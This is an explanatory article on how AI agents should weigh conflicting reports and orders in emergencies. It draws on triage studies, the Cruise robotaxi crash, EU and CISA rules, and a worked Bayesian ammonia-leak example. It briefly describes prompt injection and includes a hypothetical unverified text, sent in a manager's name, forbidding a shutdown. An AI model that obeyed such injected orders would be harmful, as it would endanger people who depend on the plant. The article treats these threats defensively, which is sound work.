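# How AI agents should handle conflicting inputs under time pressure in an emergency

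## What an emergency demands of an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Most of today's agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that reads an input and generates a reply. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or the controls of a machine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these tools and the code that connects them to the model help agents plan, remember and act with much less human involvement. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is slightly stronger and includes "little to no human oversight".

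*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, points out that a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. If an agent misreads a situation, nobody can step in before it acts unless its designers have arranged for someone to do so. This problem is worst when an agent in charge of a chemical store or a computer network receives more reports than it can check, some of them contradictory, while damage spreads.

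A decision about conflicting inputs is an emergency when three things are true at once. Harm grows with delay, so time spent checking adds to it. The agent has to decide with incomplete information; otherwise it would only need to carry out a known procedure. And some of the available actions are irreversible, so the agent can't try every option and undo the ones that fail. An action is reversible if the agent or a person can undo it soon and with little effort or harm, and much of good emergency practice is finding such an action.

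An emergency decision usually also has a deadline, after which it loses most of its value. An agent that is still reasoning at the deadline has in effect chosen to do nothing. Designers can avoid this unplanned inaction by presetting a fallback action that runs if the agent has not made a valid decision in time.

An accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 had all of these features, though no AI was involved. A lightning storm upset the plant in the morning, and the staff shut down every unit of the cracking plant but one. In that unit, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had malfunctioned and closed, while the control system showed the valve open. About five hours later, the liquid had filled the vessel and overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe failed and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *The explosion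 and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the failures the attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down. But a shutdown stops production whether or not it proves necessary, and the control room display showed the valve working normally.

An AI agent's limits should be settled before an emergency. During the emergency, the agent has to weigh evidence, choose how long to think, act or call a person, and handle contradictory orders. The last step is testing the result. Two distinctions come up throughout.

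### Conflicting accounts and conflicting orders

An evidence conflict occurs when inputs support incompatible accounts of what is happening, such as when one gas detector sounds an alarm and the one next to it reads normal. An instruction conflict occurs when inputs call for incompatible actions, such as when the operating manual requires a shutdown and a supervisor forbids it. More information can settle an evidence conflict, because the disagreement is about a fact, but an instruction conflict can remain even with perfect information, because the question is who has the authority to decide.

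A single message often contains both a claim and an order, as in "Ignore that alarm, the sensor is broken." The agent can weigh the claim about the sensor against everything else it knows, but the order binds the agent only if the sender has the right to give it. An agent that confuses the two may treat the order as proof that there is no danger, or obey a stranger because his claim sounded plausible.

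Some orders come from people with no authority to give them. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material the agent reads, such as an email or a log file, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The attack is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. The agent needs to know each input's provenance, meaning where the input came from and which other inputs it derives from, to resist this attack. It also needs provenance to weigh evidence properly, since ten messages that all copy one sensor should count as one observation.

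Even an honest contradiction can sway a language model a good deal. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how well OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, judges how urgently patients need care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. When family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a shift in the recommendation were about twelve times as high (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most shifts were towards less urgent care. The interval is wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers attribute the shifts to anchoring, which means giving one salient piece of information too much weight. Some of the shifts may be reasonable, though, because a relative's account is also evidence, and in a borderline case a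 little evidence should be enough to change the decision.

### False alarms and missed emergencies

A false alarm is an action against a danger that doesn't exist, and a missed emergency is a failure to act against a real one. Neither rate means much alone, because an agent could avoid ever missing a leak by shutting down the plant at every small change in a gauge reading, or avoid all false alarms by never acting.

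ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the true emergencies. For instance, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also failed on 35% of the non-urgent cases, presumably by giving advice that was too urgent.

Newer models look better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses and too urgent in 5.3%. The 4.7% figure makes the model look safer than it is, because most of the questions did not describe high-risk patients. Of the 50 high-risk responses from each model, 8% were not urgent enough for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and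 22% for Grok 4.1. These were different cases from one branch of medicine, so better models may not explain all of the drop from 52%.

Reported error rates also depend on the definition of an error. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found rates of insufficient urgency from 2% to 17.2% and of excessive urgency from 8% to 29%. According to the review, the 2% may reflect a stricter definition that counted only errors linked to harm.

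The trade-off between the two errors is starker in computer security. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had language models sort security alerts in a simulated company network. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they received, but they also dismissed 31 to 44% of the real attacks. The simulation is one author's work, and its logs are unusually complete, so the task would probably be harder on a real network.

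However, reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed real situations to a weather assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69 with an official US weather alert in force and 32 with none. The study varied the information and instructions the model received.

| What the model had | Calm reply during a real alert | Some alarm on a quiet day |
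|---|---|---|
| No alert data, neutral instructions | 37.7% | 96.9% |
| No alert data, told to disclose that it could not see alerts | 44.9% | 100% |
| Alert data, neutral instructions | 0% | 87.5% |
| Alert data, the product's own instructions | 0% | 0% |

Without the alerts, the model often gave false reassurance and often raised false alarms. Adding the alert data eliminated the false reassurance but left most of the false alarms. Those disappeared only with the product's own prompt and output format, which included an instruction to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. A follow-up test showed that this instruction explains part of the difference. Telling the model to admit that it could not see alerts did not help (the rise from 37.7% to 44.9% could be chance), possibly because it received no error message and had no sign that an alert existed. This is a pilot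 with one model, and Fadurudeen both built the assistant and labelled every reply for false reassurance. The false-alarm measure is also loose, since it counts even a "minor" severity rating on a quiet day.

An agent can reduce both errors at once by escalating, which means handing the decision to a person. To know when to escalate, it needs an escalation threshold, the probability of being right below which it hands the decision over. The threshold works only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the judgements that a calibrated agent holds with 80% confidence are correct.

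### People in the same position, and where the comparison fails

Control-room operators, nurses and fire commanders have faced mounting and contradictory reports for decades. In older control rooms, every alarm needed its own lamp, wiring and place on the panel, so engineers added alarms sparingly. Digital control systems made alarms easy to add, and engineers put them on nearly everything. This led to alarm floods, in which more alarms arrive during an upset than operators can read, let alone act on. HSE found that an excessive number of alarms made the operators at Milford Haven less effective. Security teams have the same trouble. In Canale's simulation, simple pattern-matching rules caught 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the rules caught 1%.

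Alarm fatigue develops more slowly than an alarm flood. People who hear many meaningless alarms stop responding to alarms. In June 2009 two Washington Metro trains collided after a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The control system did produce alerts about faulty circuits, but it produced some 8,000 a week, and US accident investigators concluded that this rate would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. It is less clear how far this applies to the general public. Lim and colleagues, whom Fadurudeen cites, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States about weather warnings and found that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

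Experienced people often decide well under pressure. The psychologist Gary Klein explains this with his recognition-primed decision model. In this model, a fire commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, thinks of an action that suits it, and imagines carrying it out. If she sees the action fail, she considers another; otherwise she takes it, without comparing a list of options. This method is fast and works with partial information, but it depends on long experience and goes wrong when the situation only looks familiar.

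A language model also produces a plausible response quickly from learned patterns, and it may share the weakness. ChatGPT Health correctly handled stroke and anaphylaxis, which are textbook emergencies, but underrated the ketoacidosis and the impending respiratory failure. The model's patterns come largely from text, while the commander has stood in burning buildings and seen how her decisions turned out. She can also look again or smell the smoke, whereas an agent has only the inputs its designers connected.

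AI agents don't tire the way people do. A model that reads each alert separately is no more tired at the eight-thousandth than at the first. This is an advantage, but the models in Canale's simulation still dismissed a third or more of the attacks. Agents can also be slow. The same models needed 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert, so a single copy working through a thousand alerts in turn would take between 15 and 100 minutes.

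Other differences have no human counterpart, or only a weak one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies cover several in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. Language models can hallucinate, or make up plausible but false answers, and their engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same alarm may get a different response another time. They may be too slow for the strict timing of a control process, they are open to prompt injection, and their false alarms add to the load on human operators. CISA recommends that plants train staff to check AI output against other sensors, including human senses. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational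 technology environments.

### An illustrative case: the ammonia store

The agent in the following example has more power than that guidance would give it. The example and its numbers are invented to make the later questions precise.

An agent monitors a store of ammonia, a toxic gas, at night. Before any signal arrives, the chance of a leak is 2%. Then the agent receives four inputs.

- Detector A alarms. It does so 90% of the time when there is a leak and 3% of the time when there is none.
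- Detector B reads normal. It does so 39% of the time when there is a leak and 97.5% of the time when there is none.
- An automatic message repeats detector A's alarm.
- A text arrives in the site manager's name: a sensor test is under way, and the agent must not shut the store down.

The agent needs the two percentages for each detector to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an input is if the emergency is real than if it is not. The automatic message came from detector A. The text contains both a claim and an order, and it may not be from the manager.

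The agent can do nothing, close a valve, call the duty engineer or shut the store down completely, and it can combine some of these. Costs are in thousands of euros.

| Event or action | Cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, with no action | 100 a minute | The harm continues until a full shutdown |
| Full shutdown | 400 | The harm stops |
| Closing the valve | 10 | Reversible; cuts the harm from a leak to 20 a minute |
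| Calling the duty engineer | 1 | She answers in 4 minutes, judges correctly, and orders a shutdown only if there is a leak |

The day shift arrives in 120 minutes. The engineer never errs and always answers, which makes her a better judge than any real person. This simplification favours calling her, but doing so means waiting 4 minutes for her to answer.

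## Deciding in advance what the agent may do

The people who run a plant should settle four things before they deploy an agent: which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval, who that person is, and what happens if nobody decides before the deadline. An emergency leaves no time to work these out. Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) reports that Oleksandr Balanutsa, a former deputy defence minister of Ukraine, told a panel on crisis management that his country had learned "the hard way" to integrate AI before a crisis. Limits set in advance also help against manipulation. If the ammonia store's engineers have fixed the agent's powers in software that the agent can't edit, a text sent in the site manager's name doesn't change them.

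Besides the duty engineer's job title, the plan needs a phone number, a deputy, and confirmation that she may order a shutdown without asking anyone else. She should also be able to see the detector readings herself, because if she has only the agent's summary, she will tend to repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Reversibility and the cost of delay

Designers can sort the agent's actions by how hard each would be to undo after a false alarm, and by how much harm each minute of delay would do in a real emergency. The agent should act without approval when an action is easy to undo and dangerous to delay. A person should approve any action that is hard to undo but can wait. When an action is both hard to undo and dangerous to delay, the best approach is often to find a reversible action that makes the delay less harmful.

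In the illustrative ammonia case, a full shutdown at first presents this difficulty. If there is a leak, waiting 4 minutes for the engineer costs €400,000, the same as a needless shutdown. Closing the valve cuts the cost of that wait to €80,000, which makes it affordable to leave the shutdown to a person.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Cost of each minute's delay if there is a leak | Who may decide |
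|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | Yes; closing it costs 10 | 80 | The agent, at once |
| Call the duty engineer | Nothing to undo; the call costs 1 | 100, or 20 with the valve closed | The agent, at once |
| Full shutdown | No; the 400 is lost | 100, or 20 with the valve closed | The duty engineer |
| Do nothing | No; harm from a leak is permanent | Doing nothing is the delay: 100, or 20 with the valve closed | The agent, but only while neither detector is in alarm |

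A late call is harmful because it delays the shutdown. "Do nothing" has its own row because otherwise the agent would always be allowed to do nothing, even though nobody had decided that.

The table leaves out reopening the valve. The agent should need the engineer's approval to reopen it, even though it can close it without approval. If there is a leak, reopening the valve raises the harm from 20 to 100 a minute. The agent shouldn't be free to undo an action just because a person can undo it.

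Whether an action is reversible also depends on the state of the plant. At Milford Haven, the vessel overfilled because its outlet valve was closed. In a real ammonia store, an engineer would have to check where the pressure goes when the valve closes before letting the agent close it on its own.

### Choosing a fallback action

By the time the fallback action runs, something has probably gone wrong. The model may have stalled, the connection may have failed, or the evidence may be too evenly balanced for the agent to decide. So the fallback should not depend on the agent's diagnosis. Its result should be tolerable under every explanation that is still plausible, even if another action would be better under the most likely one.

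At the ammonia store, doing nothing until the day shift arrives costs nothing if there is no leak but leads to 12,000 in harm if there is one. A full shutdown costs 400 either way. Closing the valve and calling the engineer costs 11 if there is no leak. If there is one, the total is 491: 10 for the valve, 1 for the call, 80 in harm during the wait and 400 for the shutdown that the engineer then orders. This fallback is 91 worse than an immediate shutdown if there is a leak and 389 better if there isn't, so it is the better of the two unless a leak is already very probable.

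In practice, the engineer might not answer, so the plan needs another step. With the valve closed, the harm from a leak reaches 400, the same as from a shutdown, after 20 minutes. The deputy should get a call well before then, and the plan should say whether the store shuts down if the deputy doesn't answer either.

The language model shouldn't run the fallback, because it may be the part that has failed. A timer in an ordinary controller can do it instead. CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and tells operators to set the performance and safety thresholds at which this happens.

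"Stop" is often the right fallback, but it could mean stopping the agent or stopping the store. Stopping only the agent leaves the store running, so a leak keeps doing 100 of harm a minute, while stopping the store loses the 400. Some things can't safely stop at all, such as an aircraft in flight or a ventilator that is breathing for a patient. A car that stops in a traffic lane may block a fire engine, and a whole fleet can block streets, as Waymo's stalled robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco. Designers therefore have good reason to want a cleverer fallback, but one usually needs a correct diagnosis to work.

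### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its cars were programmed to respond to a collision by either staying where they were or pulling over out of traffic to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The relevant standard defines this only as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash of 2 October 2023 from two reports that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver hit a woman crossing against the signal and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds later. About a twentieth of a second after that, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging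 her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The car pulled over because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, despite contrary evidence on board. The car had still classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before it hit her, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but neither identified nor tracked them. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the parts apparently worked as built, and the design was inadequate for the situation. Pulling over was also largely pointless because, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car was already in the lane next to the curb and failed to recognise this.

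A much cruder rule ended the dragging. The woman's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a mode that slows the car to a halt. Without it, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The rule worked even though the software never recognised that anyone was under the car, whereas the choice to pull over depended on the software diagnosing a crash as it happened.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move again, and that all pedestrians, including any under the vehicle, must be located first. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman guesses, plausibly, that public anger over stranded robotaxis pushed Cruise towards a design that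 cleared the road quickly.

Cruise's plan for its people failed too. Staff didn't follow the response playbook because it was "too manually intensive". The remote contractors had seen the collision and the start of the pull-over, but Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, and it was a bystander who called them. The first unambiguous message about the dragging reached Cruise's crisis team at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

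On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the department's stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes Cruise as saying that after some collisions the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

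The two reports are not neutral. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light. That makes the damaging details about the second movement more credible, since Cruise had no reason to invent them. The first impact is more open to dispute. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's conclusion that the other driver caused it by launching the woman into the car's path. Koopman cites the same Exponent report to note that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

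### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes certain systems as high-risk rather than reserving emergency decisions for people, so companies may sell and use these systems if they meet a list of requirements. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* summarises the relevant clause as including systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise emergency services, or triage emergency patients.

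The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a program as high-risk if it sorts calls to the emergency number 112 by urgency or flags life-threatening calls in a queue, even if a human call-taker makes the final decision. A wildfire system that automatically dispatches crews is also high-risk, but one that only forecasts where fires may spread is outside the clause. So is a tool that transcribes a panicked caller and picks out keywords, because it doesn't judge how urgent the call is. The test is whether the system affects who gets help first, whether or not a person has the final say. The Commission's classification guidelines are still a draft, according to McCann FitzGerald's title, so some of these borderline examples may change.

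AIOTI's *Response Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025) lists human oversight among the requirements for high-risk systems, along with record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and security. These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, after delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements apply to emergency-call, dispatch and triage systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

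An agent at an ammonia store might count as a safety component of a product, although it isn't on the emergency-call list. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or automation unrelated to safety. But it counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by calling a valve controller a convenience. However, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU is moving to sector-specific rules for AI built into machinery. The AI Act's own oversight requirement would then not apply directly.

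CISA's December 2025 guidance on industrial control systems is voluntary but stricter about what an agent should control. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can grow before operators notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, operators should add points where a person steps in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor. CISA also prefers designs in which data flows out of the control network and the AI has no standing connection back in, so an agent could call the duty engineer but not close the valve.

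That would prevent a fooled or faulty agent from operating the plant's equipment. At the ammonia store, however, the valve would stay open until the engineer answered, unless a conventional controller closed it. The controller is probably the better choice if a simple rule such as "close when either detector alarms" is good enough. The agent is more useful when the right response depends on many inputs that no simple rule covers, but its judgement is also harder to check in those cases.

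CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A plan that hands control of the plant back to people therefore has to include practice at running it by hand.

### Should a person take every grave decision?

Officials on the panel that Khaleej Times covered argued that people must always make the final decision in a crisis. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the national operations centre of the United Arab Emirates' emergency authority, said response teams often had only 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones, but people still made the decision. In one case, operators delayed an interception because civilians were below. Al Dhaheri would leave routine disruptions such as power cuts to AI.

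The strongest reason for this view is that a grave decision may depend on a fact that nobody connected to the system. A person can notice the civilians even if no designer thought to include them. Somebody also has to answer for the result, and Balanutsa placed that responsibility on whoever presses the button. One operator's bad judgement also affects only one decision at a time, while Cruise's software defect was in 950 cars. However, the 90-second example comes from trained teams already watching their screens, and the article doesn't report how often they were right. The example is therefore little evidence of how well an engineer would decide when phoned at night.

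The objection to requiring human approval is that some deadlines are too short for any human to respond. The Cruise car had 0.78 seconds to brake after the woman entered its lane, while the remote staff took up to five seconds just to connect. Requiring their approval to brake would have guaranteed the collision.

Even when there is time to ask for a person's approval, it may mean little. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the *Financial Times*, describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even after a warning not to. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. The column uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't really control. If the approval is a formality, it adds delay and gives everyone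 a false sense of safety. People also judge badly under pressure when no machine is involved. Ben Kite, a retired British general on the same panel, said that crisis failures rarely come from a lack of information and more often come from how people interpret it.

Grave decisions need different treatment depending on whether they can wait. For the Cruise car, braking and moving again were both grave decisions. The car had to brake within a second, but it could have waited to move again, although it would have blocked a lane. The decision at the ammonia store can also wait once the valve is closed, because a leak then causes a loss of 80 over the 4 minutes that the engineer needs. Where a holding action such as braking or closing a valve is available, the objection about short deadlines is much weaker, and a person should make the irreversible decision. Automation bias is still a worry, so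 the engineer needs her own view of the detectors.

When no holding action exists and the deadline is too short for a person to respond, people can only decide beforehand, by writing a rule. Supporters of human control can accept this because a person still made the choice. But a rule can fail in a situation its writers didn't foresee, as the Cruise engineers' rule did. Such rules are safer when a simple, direct measurement triggers them, as the wheel slip did, than when they rely on the agent's account of what has happened. If a plant has no holding action and no reliable measurement, its operators should probably keep someone on watch in the control room, because an engineer 4 minutes away would respond too late.

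## Weighing evidence that conflicts

Before an agent can use the powers its designers gave it, it has to estimate how likely the emergency is. At the ammonia store, it must combine two conflicting detector readings, a repeated alarm and a text message into one probability. The calculation is short, but choosing which inputs to include is harder, and language models often choose wrongly.

### Sorting the inputs

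An agent should sort its inputs before responding to them. If it handles them in the order they arrive, it may spend its time on whichever system sends the most messages. It should group messages that derive from the same detector, then rank the groups by how much harm each could indicate and how little time remains to prevent it. It should also set aside any input that couldn't change the decision, whether true or false.

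During a gas leak, an AI agent can set aside a warning that tomorrow's ammonia delivery will be late, because the delay doesn't affect what the agent should do now. It needs to consider a report that a ventilation fan has stopped, because the fan affects where gas collects. The agent should keep any input it sets aside, since that input may matter after the next reading.

Engineers who design control rooms commonly use EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator during normal running. ISA-18.2 puts the most an operator can manage at about two per ten minutes and defines more than ten as an alarm flood. By HSE's count, the two operators at Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.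 Even if they split the alarms evenly, each had about 125 per ten minutes, more than twelve times the flood limit.

ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for signals that need a timely response from the operator, which rules out messages that nobody could act on. Engineers set each alarm's priority by the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond. They aim for roughly 5% of alarms at high priority, 15% at medium and 80% at low, because operators can't use priority to choose between alarms if most are labeled "high".

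These are limits on human attention, so they apply to what an agent passes on to people but not to what it can read. An agent that messages the duty engineer every minute overloads her just as an alarm flood would.

Irrelevant inputs can also harm the agent's own reasoning. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) measured how surrounding text changes that reasoning. The paper tested five models on hard mathematics and science problems, presented alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, or next to a second problem in the same message. The models' reasoning was usually much shorter, by up to 74%, when the problem was not presented alone.

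Less reasoning didn't always mean worse answers. The 74% cut came from Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that followed another question, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. But when Shakespeare preceded the same science questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by about two thirds, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. A closer look at two of the models found that accuracy fell most on medium and hard problems. As an exception to the shortening, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly more than usual on mathematics problems that followed another problem.

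The models mostly dropped checking. In a follow-up with Qwen3-32B, the first candidate answer came only 12% sooner when irrelevant text preceded the problem, but the reasoning after that answer shrank by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then cut off the end of nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue for a few dozen words. The model ended its reasoning there in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text before the problem, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of it. It also wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less often when the irrelevant text was present.

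An agent with contradictory alarms needs this kind of second look. The experiments had no deadline and no conflicting evidence, so the size of the effect in an emergency is unknown. Instructions and extra training helped only a little, which makes removing irrelevant inputs a more promising option. The agent could first select the relevant inputs, then give only those, in a fresh context, to the model that judges whether there is a leak.

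### Combining evidence by odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The agent updates the current odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. It can then convert the result back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

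In the illustrative ammonia case, a 2% chance of a leak equals odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204. Detector A's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 30 (90% ÷ 3%), and detector B's normal reading has a ratio of 0.4 (39% ÷ 97.5%).

| Input | Multiply the odds by | Odds of a leak | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.0204 | 2% |
| Detector A alarms | 30 | 0.612 | 38% |
| Detector B reads normal | 0.4 | 0.245 | 20% |
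| Automatic message, wrongly counted as a new alarm | 30 | 7.35 | 88% |

Counting cases gives the same 20%. Out of 10,000 situations like this one, 200 involve a leak, and in about 70 of those detector A alarms while detector B reads normal. The other 9,800 involve no leak, but the same readings occur in about 287 of them. So about 70 of the 357 situations with these readings involve a leak.

The probability of a leak after detector A's alarm is only 38%, even though A raises a false alarm just 3% of the time, because leaks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones. A vote between the two detectors would be a tie, but their readings don't cancel out in the odds, because A's alarm is stronger evidence than B's silence. Detector B misses 39% of leaks, perhaps because it hangs where gas seldom drifts, so its silence is only weak evidence against a leak.

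The final probability depends on the estimated rates. If detector A raised false alarms 6% of the time instead of 3%, the probability would be 11%, and at 1% it would be 42%. A plant can estimate false alarms from its logs, but real leaks are rare, so the 90% and the 39% would have to come from tests with released gas or from the manufacturer. The agent should treat 20% as a rough figure and check whether any plausible value would change its decision.

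The calculation leaves out the text message sent in the site manager's name, and nobody has confirmed who sent it. It also assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, so a false alarm from one doesn't change how likely the other is to be wrong.

### Why provenance matters more than the number of reports

The automatic message follows every alarm from detector A, true or false. Once the agent has counted the alarm, the message is just as probable without a leak as with one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.245. An agent that mistakes the message for an independent alarm multiplies the odds by 30 again and puts the probability of a leak at 88%. It now considers a leak very likely instead of unlikely, although nothing about the store has changed, and it may choose a different response when it weighs the consequences of each action.

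For each new input, the agent should ask how much more probable a leak makes it, given the evidence already counted. A hundred copies of an alarm the agent has already counted would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave its estimate unchanged, but a message from a guard who smelled ammonia himself could change the estimate a lot.

Inputs can share a source of error without being copies. Suppose the store had another detector, C, with the same rates as detector A, and half of each detector's false alarms came from cleaning fumes, which always set off both. When A raised a false alarm, C would also raise one about half the time, instead of 3% of the time. An alarm from C after one from A would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 instead of 30, and would raise the probability of a leak from 20% to about 30%.

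*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether language models can handle this kind of overlap. In each of 2,976 invented puzzles, two sources give three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and any one report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly reports from the same source share errors, and gave the models all of the rates. A program could calculate the exact probability from the same rates, for comparison with the models' answers.

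Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level. The table shows the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, where a single independent report has a weight of 1.

| Shared error between a source's reports | Correct weight | Weight Haiku 5.5 gave |
|---|---|---|
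| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (in effect, copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

With full overlap, Haiku treated three copies almost as three separate reports. Two open models did worse, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often just repeated the starting probability. These differences may be due more to reasoning than to the models themselves, since Opus and Sol reasoned before answering while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off.

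The best models, Opus and Sol, gave nearly identical answers whether a report was replaced with an exact copy of another report or a paraphrase of it. An agent built on such a model should therefore recognise a reworded alarm as a repeat of the old one, provided it has information about where the message came from.

The near-perfect scores also depended on exact rates, which a real plant seldom has. In an exploratory test, Shao and colleagues withheld some of the rates and described the overlap only in words. Opus then matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 puzzles, and Sol in 435. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because the models no longer had the information the exact answer requires.

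### How language models settle a conflict

Without exact rates, a model has to rely on rougher cues, such as which report is newest or how many sources agree. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these cues separately. The model must predict whether a risk that rises or falls over time will be high or low a minute later. It gets a list of readings and a written summary that point in opposite directions, and only one of them is right. The seven open models tested have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size.

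The models had consistent leanings. The four Qwen3 models favoured numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned towards text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Nearly all gave more weight to whichever source came last in the prompt. Under Bayes' rule the order doesn't matter, since multiplying the odds by 0.4 and then by 30 gives the same result as multiplying by 30 first.

When one source was newer, the models usually followed it. They less consistently discounted a source that showed signs of missing or corrupted data. Preferring new information makes sense when the situation is changing, but it can mislead an agent that looks only at when a message arrived. At the ammonia store, the automatic message arrives after detector B's normal reading but repeats an observation from before that reading. The agent needs to know when the observation was made as well as when the message was sent.

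The reliability test is a little unfair to the models, though. The researchers made the numbers unreliable by deleting about half of them, which leaves a series incomplete but not false. In one published example, every remaining reading is 0.36 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the correct answer is "high" because the written summary is right by design. It is reasonable for a model to rely on the remaining readings in that case.

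The models made their worst errors when the researchers added an outside forecast to one of the two sources. According to the prompt, a forecasting tool had analysed the same observations, so the forecast was based on evidence the model already had, like the automatic message at the store. The forecast was always wrong. Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero when the forecast came after the observations, while Llama and Mistral were less affected. All seven models are small by current standards, and Carletti and colleagues read off each model's preferred answer without letting it reason first, so larger models that reason may do better.

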